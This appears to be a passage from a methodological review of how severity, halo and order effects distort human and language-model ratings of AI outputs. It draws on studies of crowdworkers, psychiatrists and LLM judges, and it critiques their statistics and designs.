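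The new ranking is plausible, but without an independent measure of quality, nobody knows whether it is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each system separately, after failing to estimate a version that included all the systems as a factor. Separate fits don't necessarily share a zero point, so part of the change in ranking could come from how the software set each scale. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

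### Correcting for an overall impression

Adjusting for severity does not remove halo. Ito and Kashima built a correction specifically for halo, starting from a basic model without it. Their basic model treats the score x that worker j gives text i on criterion m as a draw from a bell curve:

xᵢⱼₘ ~ N(tᵢ + qᵢₘ + bⱼ + cₘ, rᵢₘ + wⱼₘ)

The first expression in the brackets is the mean, and the second is the variance.

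- tᵢ is the text's true overall quality.
- qᵢₘ is how much better or worse the text is on this criterion.
- bⱼ is the worker's bias, which is positive for a lenient worker.
- cₘ is the tendency of this criterion to get high or low scores.
- rᵢₘ and wⱼₘ are the amounts of random variation due to the text and the worker.

The corrected model adds a hidden overall impression, μ, for each worker and text. Its mean is the text's true quality plus the worker's bias, and its variance is 1:

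μᵢⱼ ~ N(tᵢ + bⱼ, 1)

This impression then shifts all of the worker's scores for that text:

xᵢⱼₘ ~ N(μᵢⱼ + qᵢₘ + cₘ, rᵢ + wⱼ)

Ito and Kashima assume that a worker who scores all the criteria at once is about equally variable on each, so they no longer let the random variation depend on the criterion.

Suppose a text has a true quality of 3 and a worker has a bias of 0.5. The worker's impression will average 3.5, but a good opening raises it to 4.5. If the text's correctness is 1.5 points below its overall quality, its tone is 0.5 points above, and cₘ is zero, the expected scores are 3 for correctness and 5 for tone, instead of 2 and 4 without the good opening.

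The software uses only the scores to estimate the hidden values that best explain them. The basic model treats five high scores from one worker as five separate pieces of evidence that the text is good, while the corrected model allows that they could all come from one favourable impression. If each score has a random variance of 0.5, the average of the five has an error variance of 0.1 in the basic model but 1.1 in the corrected one. The corrected model therefore raises its estimate of quality less when only one worker is enthusiastic.

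To test this, Ito and Kashima took simultaneous scores from five to ten workers and estimated the quality of each text. They treated the average of 100 separate ratings as the truth for each text and criterion, then measured how well the estimated ranking matched it. They repeated this 20 times for each number of workers. The table shows the correlations averaged over the six group sizes, where 1 is a perfect match. The "impression only" model includes the hidden impression but keeps separate variances for each criterion.

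| | Reviews: basic | Reviews: impression only | Reviews: full correction | Profiles: basic | Profiles: impression only | Profiles: full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True overall quality (t) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Organization | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Writing style | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
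| Readability | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Overall score | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The full correction improved the estimates of true overall quality a lot for the restaurant reviews but only slightly for the profiles. Results for individual criteria were mixed. For the profiles, the full correction did worse than the basic model on all five. Using the hidden impression alone improved the estimates on every criterion for the reviews and made little overall difference for the profiles. Ito and Kashima acknowledge that their model doesn't predict criterion quality consistently, and suspect the reason is that it ignores relations between criteria.

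Another possible reason is that, in the model, the impression adds the same amount to every score. In the worked example, correctness and tone are two points apart with or without the good opening. But the main sign of halo in Ito and Kashima's experiment was that scores on different criteria moved closer together. The model has no term for how much a particular worker shrinks the differences between criteria, so it can correct a general rise in scores but can't restore those differences.

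The size of the gains is also uncertain. For the coherence of reviews, the basic model's correlation was 0.54 with seven workers but 0.08 with ten. Adding workers should not make the estimate that much worse, so the results must depend heavily on which workers the researchers happened to draw or on how well the software fitted the model. A plain average of the workers' scores would have been a useful comparison, but the results tables include only the four versions of the model.

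The benchmark may also contain halo, because separate rating doesn't rule out a general impression that most workers share. A correction that reproduced this shared halo would score better on the test.

No statistical correction can recover an error that no rater noticed. If five people miss the wrong dose in the paracetamol answer and all give it 4 for correctness, their scores don't distinguish it from an accurate answer. If a sixth person notices and gives it 1, the average falls only to 3.5, and a model may attribute part of the low score to that person's severity or to random variation. Before applying any correction, the evaluator should have someone reread the answer and check the dose.

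## Comparisons of crowdworkers, experts and language-model judges

To find out whether a pharmacist, a crowdworker or a language-model judge is least likely to give the paracetamol answer a 4 for safety, an evaluator needs all three to score the same outputs with the same rubric. The outputs and criteria should also appear in the same order, or be shuffled in the same way, for all three. Otherwise, differences in the task could cause the differences in scores. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, for example, physicians and lay people scored the same 90 medical answers but on different criteria, so nobody can tell from their scores which group was more severe.

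The criteria also have to mean the same thing to each group. If crowdworkers take "safety" to mean that an answer contains nothing offensive, and pharmacists take it to mean that following the answer won't harm anyone, the two groups are scoring different criteria under one name. The table below shows two groups' invented scores for correctness, clarity and tone, in that order. Each of the last three rows changes one thing about the second group.

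| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 2, 5, 5 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Second group, more severe | 1, 4, 4 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Second group, stronger halo | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Second group, stricter about tone | 2, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 1 |

The group with the stronger halo has the same average as the first group for both answers, so comparing averages would miss the difference in halo. The group that is stricter about tone would look severe on average, although it agrees completely with the first group about correctness and clarity. Evaluators therefore need to compare groups on each criterion separately and look at the spread of scores within each answer.

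### Crowdworkers and experts

Cong and colleagues used a dataset that meets most of these conditions. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of its 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The main analysis pools the scores from both groups. In a check that leaves out the crowdworkers, the rank correlation between the human estimates of quality and those of seven language-model judges rises from 0.41 to 0.69.

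Dropping five of eight raters would normally increase random error and lower the correlation. The crowdworkers' scores therefore probably contained a lot of error, or reflected a different idea of a good summary. A rank correlation can't distinguish between these explanations or show a difference in severity.

In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed a far larger share of errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. This suggests a halo effect rather than general leniency, which should have led them to miss a similar share in every kind of answer. The researchers seem to have been less affected by tone, although they may also have checked facts more thoroughly. A paid expert in a hurry might do no better than the crowdworkers.

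Less is known about raters from different countries or backgrounds. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites the DICES dataset of safety ratings of AI conversations as showing that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. The disagreement could come from differences in severity, halo or what raters understand by "unsafe". Suppose raters in one country mark more conversations as unsafe. If the gap is similar on every criterion, they are probably more severe. If it appears only on criteria such as offensiveness, the two countries may have different standards for what is offensive. If one rude remark also lowers their scores for factual accuracy, that suggests halo. Translating the rubric could produce any of these patterns, so a comparison across languages needs bilingual raters who score some outputs with both versions.

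Jafari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which experts often failed to settle disagreements among crowdworkers and introduced new ones. In their own study, Jafari and colleagues examine how well experts agree with each other.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages that a person might send a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and other mental health problems. Four language models, all now superseded, answered each message. Three psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then separately scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. They had the full rubric beside each answer but did not know which model had written it.

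The table gives each psychiatrist's average and the intraclass correlation for a single rater. ("Seriousness of harm" is the criterion that the rubric calls severity, a word reserved here for the rater effect.)

| Criterion | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
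| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |

All eight correlations are well below 0.40, the usual cut-off for poor reliability. Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement is principled. In interviews after the scoring, expert A said that the first question is always whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about empathy and actionability because they determine whether a person seeks help, and expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of the three scores reflects no expert's judgement.

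Their best evidence comes from the boundaries criterion, which covers how clearly an answer states the model's limits and advises professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. This is restriction of range on one criterion, and C used other parts of the scale elsewhere. It isn't central tendency, because 2 is not the middle of the scale. It doesn't look like halo either, since C's scores for boundaries and empathy had a correlation of only 0.05, although scores that are nearly all the same can't correlate reliably with anything.

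C's interview offers a simpler explanation. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few answers did. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Someone could test this explanation by checking whether the 28 answers that didn't get a 2 contain more of the reminders C wanted than the rest.

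These are different standards, but the rubric may have caused the conflict. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as clearly stating the model's role and recommending professional care when needed. An answer that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. Asking about each in a separate yes-or-no question might have removed most of the disagreement from the scores. The psychiatrists could still disagree about whether a chatbot must always include a disclaimer, but developers could then settle that question openly instead of averaging a 4 with a 2.

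Two of the statistics for this criterion are weaker evidence than they seem. When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. But C gave nearly everything a 2, so we would expect about 157 such cases even if C's scores were unrelated to A's. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. A consistent difference in severity can also make alpha negative. If three raters gave every answer 4, 4 and 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two raters ranked any answers in opposite orders.

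The harm scores complicate the argument that C had a coherent outlook. Jafari and colleagues treat C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 as evidence that C saw more potential harm than the others, which would fit C's low scores for empathy and boundaries. But in their printed rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed it, C saw the least harm while giving the lowest average on five of the other six criteria. C could reasonably have found the answers harmless but not very helpful, though that isn't the outlook the paper describes. If C instead read the scale backwards, C rated most answers as close to the most dangerous possible, which is hard to believe.

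### Halo among the psychiatrists

Scores for the seriousness and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk instead of judging the two criteria separately. They may be right, but the rubric could also produce much of the correlation, because an answer with nothing harmful in it gets a 5 for both, and most scores were high. If the correlation pools the three psychiatrists' scores, differences in how severely they scored also raised it, because each psychiatrist had almost the same average on both criteria. A better test would use only answers with some harmful content, such as one with a serious but unlikely risk and another with a minor but likely one.

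Psychiatrist B's scores are stronger evidence of halo. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A's. An answer can be warm without mentioning its limits, and all three psychiatrists read the same answers, so a true correlation between the two qualities can't alone explain the difference between A and B. B's view that empathy matters most doesn't explain it well either, because it is a reason to give empathy more weight in an overall judgement, but not to score an empathetic answer higher on boundaries. B may have understood boundaries partly as caring advice to see a professional, which would make some of the correlation legitimate.

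An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by adding a sentence such as "I'm an AI, not a doctor" to some answers and changing nothing else. B's boundaries score should rise. If the empathy score rises too, that would suggest a halo effect, because a disclaimer doesn't make an answer warmer.

Differences in severity also explain part of the low agreement. Psychiatrist A scored higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, and the study's reported intraclass correlation counts a consistent gap like this as disagreement. The answers may also have been too similar in quality. When most outputs deserve a 4 or 5, small differences between raters can outweigh the differences between outputs. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study can't measure how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

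Jafari and colleagues also emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Scores deviated from their average by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. Different attitudes to risk would explain this, but so could a halo effect. If one alarming sentence changes a psychiatrist's whole impression of an answer, all eight scores move and disagreement grows on every criterion.

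The researchers recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they begin, and keeping their scores separate instead of averaging them. This would preserve C's standard for disclaimers, but it would also preserve any halo in B's scores and label it as a clinical outlook.

### How severe language models are

Language-model judges can differ in severity far more than trained people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared 12 of them on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which people had scored on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. Every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation could not have told how severe it was.

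The same audit used four sets of English-language essays, each scored by two trained people. The people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the most lenient and most severe of 11 models were 15% to 33% apart. Larger groups usually have more extreme members, so the audit also compared standard deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's. But training is meant to give people a common standard, whereas the models had only a condensed scoring guide. The psychiatrists had much less practice together, and A and C were about 14% of the scale apart. Their task was also very different, so the comparison shows only that a 1% gap isn't typical of all human raters.

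A model's severity can also change when its developer updates it. The average Brazilian essay score fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. All five updates tested in the audit changed scores by more than chance would explain. A finding that a judge is as severe as experts therefore applies only to the version tested, and evaluators need to rescore a fixed set of outputs after each update.

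Subtracting a judge's average difference from people reduces its error only modestly. With 100 human-scored essays to estimate that difference, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. The correction reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on the human scores. The human scores came from online marking services that don't identify their raters, so they are not an error-free standard. Averaging scores from repeated calls to the same model made them more stable but no more accurate.

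A single correction also fails if the judge is too severe on some criteria and too lenient on others. Sachdeva and Boudol found this pattern when nine language models used a ten-question hate-speech survey to rate social media comments written by people. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a "severe" rater in their study is *less* ready to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater.

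However, the gap depended on the question. The models were especially likely to say that a comment was hate speech, but generally less likely than their overall severity predicted to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models took the questions about extreme content more literally and applied the hate speech label more broadly than people did. People and models may therefore have understood the same questions differently.

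The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. All nine models were more likely to find hateful features in comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally less likely to find them in comments about gay people. If a model has a similar bias when judging AI outputs, a single estimate of its overall severity would hide it.

### Halo in people and language models

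*LLM Judges as Raters* at first seemed to show that language models have more halo than people, but the people had scored different essays, in a different language and on different criteria. The 12 models' residual halo on the Brazilian essays averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two of the Claude models to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. The average for the trained people was 0.148.

The audit therefore had 11 models score two sets of English essays on the same criteria as the trained people and calibrated everyone together.

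| | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second essay set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model had more residual halo than the more affected human rater on either set, so these results give no credible evidence that the models have more halo than trained people.

Because the calibration included 11 models and only two people, an impression shared by the models counts as essay quality, while one shared only by the two people looks like halo. The result therefore does not establish that the models have less halo than people. Repeating the calibration with equal numbers of people and models would reduce this problem. The audit leaves the question unresolved and reports that the second check was done only after the first result was known.

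In the audit, six of the cheaper models also scored each criterion in a separate call. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. Ito and Kashima found a similar result with crowdworkers, but day-to-day changes in mood can't explain the drop in language models. But a model's scores also vary randomly between calls. Separate calls make that variation independent for each criterion, which would lower the correlations even if the model distinguished the criteria no better.

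In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three researchers label 200 pieces of AI-written feedback on computer-science assignments, using 16 criteria that included clarity, motivational tone and three kinds of hallucination. They conclude that the human reviewers tended to judge each piece as a whole, while the language-model reviewer separated the criteria more mechanically.

The design makes this hard to interpret as a difference in halo. After 16 practice items, the researchers divided the remaining feedback among themselves. If one of them was more lenient on every criterion, all the scores for that person's items would be higher, so the criteria would correlate in the combined data even if nobody showed halo. Scores from a single language model don't contain these differences between raters.

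Low correlations between criteria are not necessarily better. Specific feedback tends to be better at identifying a student's weaknesses, so a good reviewer's scores for specificity and for identifying weaknesses should correlate somewhat. Without further training, the models agreed only to a limited extent with the human experts on content quality, so some of their apparent ability to separate the criteria may have been error.

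In a study of news summaries, Cong and colleagues measured how far the scores given by language models and by people were from the ones a many-facet Rasch model expected. They interpret large distances as a sign that something is hard for that group to judge. For consistency with the source article, 75% of the summaries were above the language models' median distance, and 51% were above the people's median. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

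A judge who separates the criteria well can give scores far from the expected ones, because the model that produces the expected scores assigns each summary a single level of quality. The language models may have scored inconsistently, or they may have detected errors that didn't affect their scores on other criteria. Someone would have to check the summaries to find out which.

### Order effects in language models

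A language-model judge that scores several criteria at once can be sensitive to their order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models on 96 stories written by people, scored on six criteria, and 400 machine-written news summaries, scored on four. They moved each criterion through every position on the list. For four criteria, they used the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123, plus the reverse of each, so each criterion appeared in each position twice.

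A criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, one for each combination of model and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the model and the texts. The largest was 0.80. The text was the same each time, so differences in quality can't explain these gaps.

This order effect is not necessarily a halo effect, because Xu and colleagues measured how a criterion's average changed, not whether the scores for different criteria became more alike. Their rotations also keep most of the same criteria side by side. With four criteria, the first and third are not adjacent in any of the eight orders. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against Kim's idea that scoring one criterion influences the score for a similar one next to it.

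Averaging scores over different orders of the criteria improved the match with human scores in 6 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Shuffling the criteria at random worked about as well as carefully rotating them. The models gave scores without reasons, so the effect may differ in size for judges that explain their scores. The test also didn't include the newest commercial models.

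The order in which the rubric listed the scores also mattered. When the rubric described each score from 1 to 5, Xu and colleagues rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no preference for a position should then choose each position 20% of the time. On the stories and summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position about 30% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first about 27% of the time. A rule such as "put the lowest score first" would therefore affect judges differently.

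Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their survey, so that the models answered the genocide question first and the sentiment question last. Most of the nine models became less likely to call comments hateful, but the change was significant for only four, the four least capable on a general index. The largest shift was for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing a more hateful response over the one just below it fell by almost half. Asking each question separately left the models' severity largely unchanged.

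Neither study had people score the same texts under the same changes in order as the language models, so we can't tell whether the models are more sensitive to order. The average organization score from Kim's essay raters changed by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale when the criteria came in random order. That looks small beside the gaps for language models, but the essays, rubric and orders were different. Xu and colleagues also compared the best and worst of several positions, which makes gaps look larger than comparing two fixed orders would.

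There is less evidence on the order of information *within* an output. When Hämäläinen adapted Asch's adjective test, the three language models didn't consistently show the human pattern. But many of Asch's students didn't show it either, and a list of adjectives is much shorter than a typical AI answer, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a judge would discount the wrong dose at the end of the paracetamol answer.

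### When agreement comes from a shared bias

Developers usually validate a language-model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. This works if the people are right. Suppose that 20 of 100 well-written medical answers contain a dangerous error, and that human raters miss 15 of them because the writing impresses them. One judge agrees with the raters on all 100 answers. A second judge differs only in catching 13 of the errors they missed, so it agrees with them on 87. A developer who selects for agreement will choose the first judge, even though it passes 15 dangerous answers and the second passes only two.

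A language-model judge can learn this kind of bias from people, because developers train language models on human writing and often on human preferences. If raters have rewarded confident prose regardless of its accuracy, a model may learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality. Fine-tuning a judge on human scores can pass on such biases more directly. In Qian and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels best after training on 100 examples that contained labels but no reasons. If the human reviewers' overall impressions had influenced those labels, the training would have rewarded the model for reproducing that influence. We therefore can't tell from the higher agreement whether the model learned to apply the rubric or to copy the reviewers' halo effect.

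Models can also influence people's labels. Qian and colleagues' reviewers could consult labels and explanations from two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-pro, while labelling hallucinations. The reviewers made the final decisions, but the study later tested both models as judges against these human labels, so the comparison was not fully independent.

People and model judges may use the same shortcuts, such as trusting an answer with a polished opening, even if neither has influenced the other. Scoring many criteria can make their agreement look more convincing than it is. On a form with eight criteria, if one good impression raises every score from both the person and the model, they will seem to agree on eight separate things.

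Evaluators can test whether people and a language-model judge share a bias by planting errors in answers and checking both against the known errors instead of against each other. If each misses 15 of 20 errors and their misses are unrelated, they should have about 11 misses in common. If they miss the same 15, their misses have a common cause. Polished writing could be hiding the errors, or some errors could be hard for anyone to spot. Planting the same errors in well-written and badly written versions of each answer would separate these explanations, since polished prose doesn't make a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, harder to look up. If both miss more errors in the well-written versions, their agreement about those answers is not evidence that the answers are safe.
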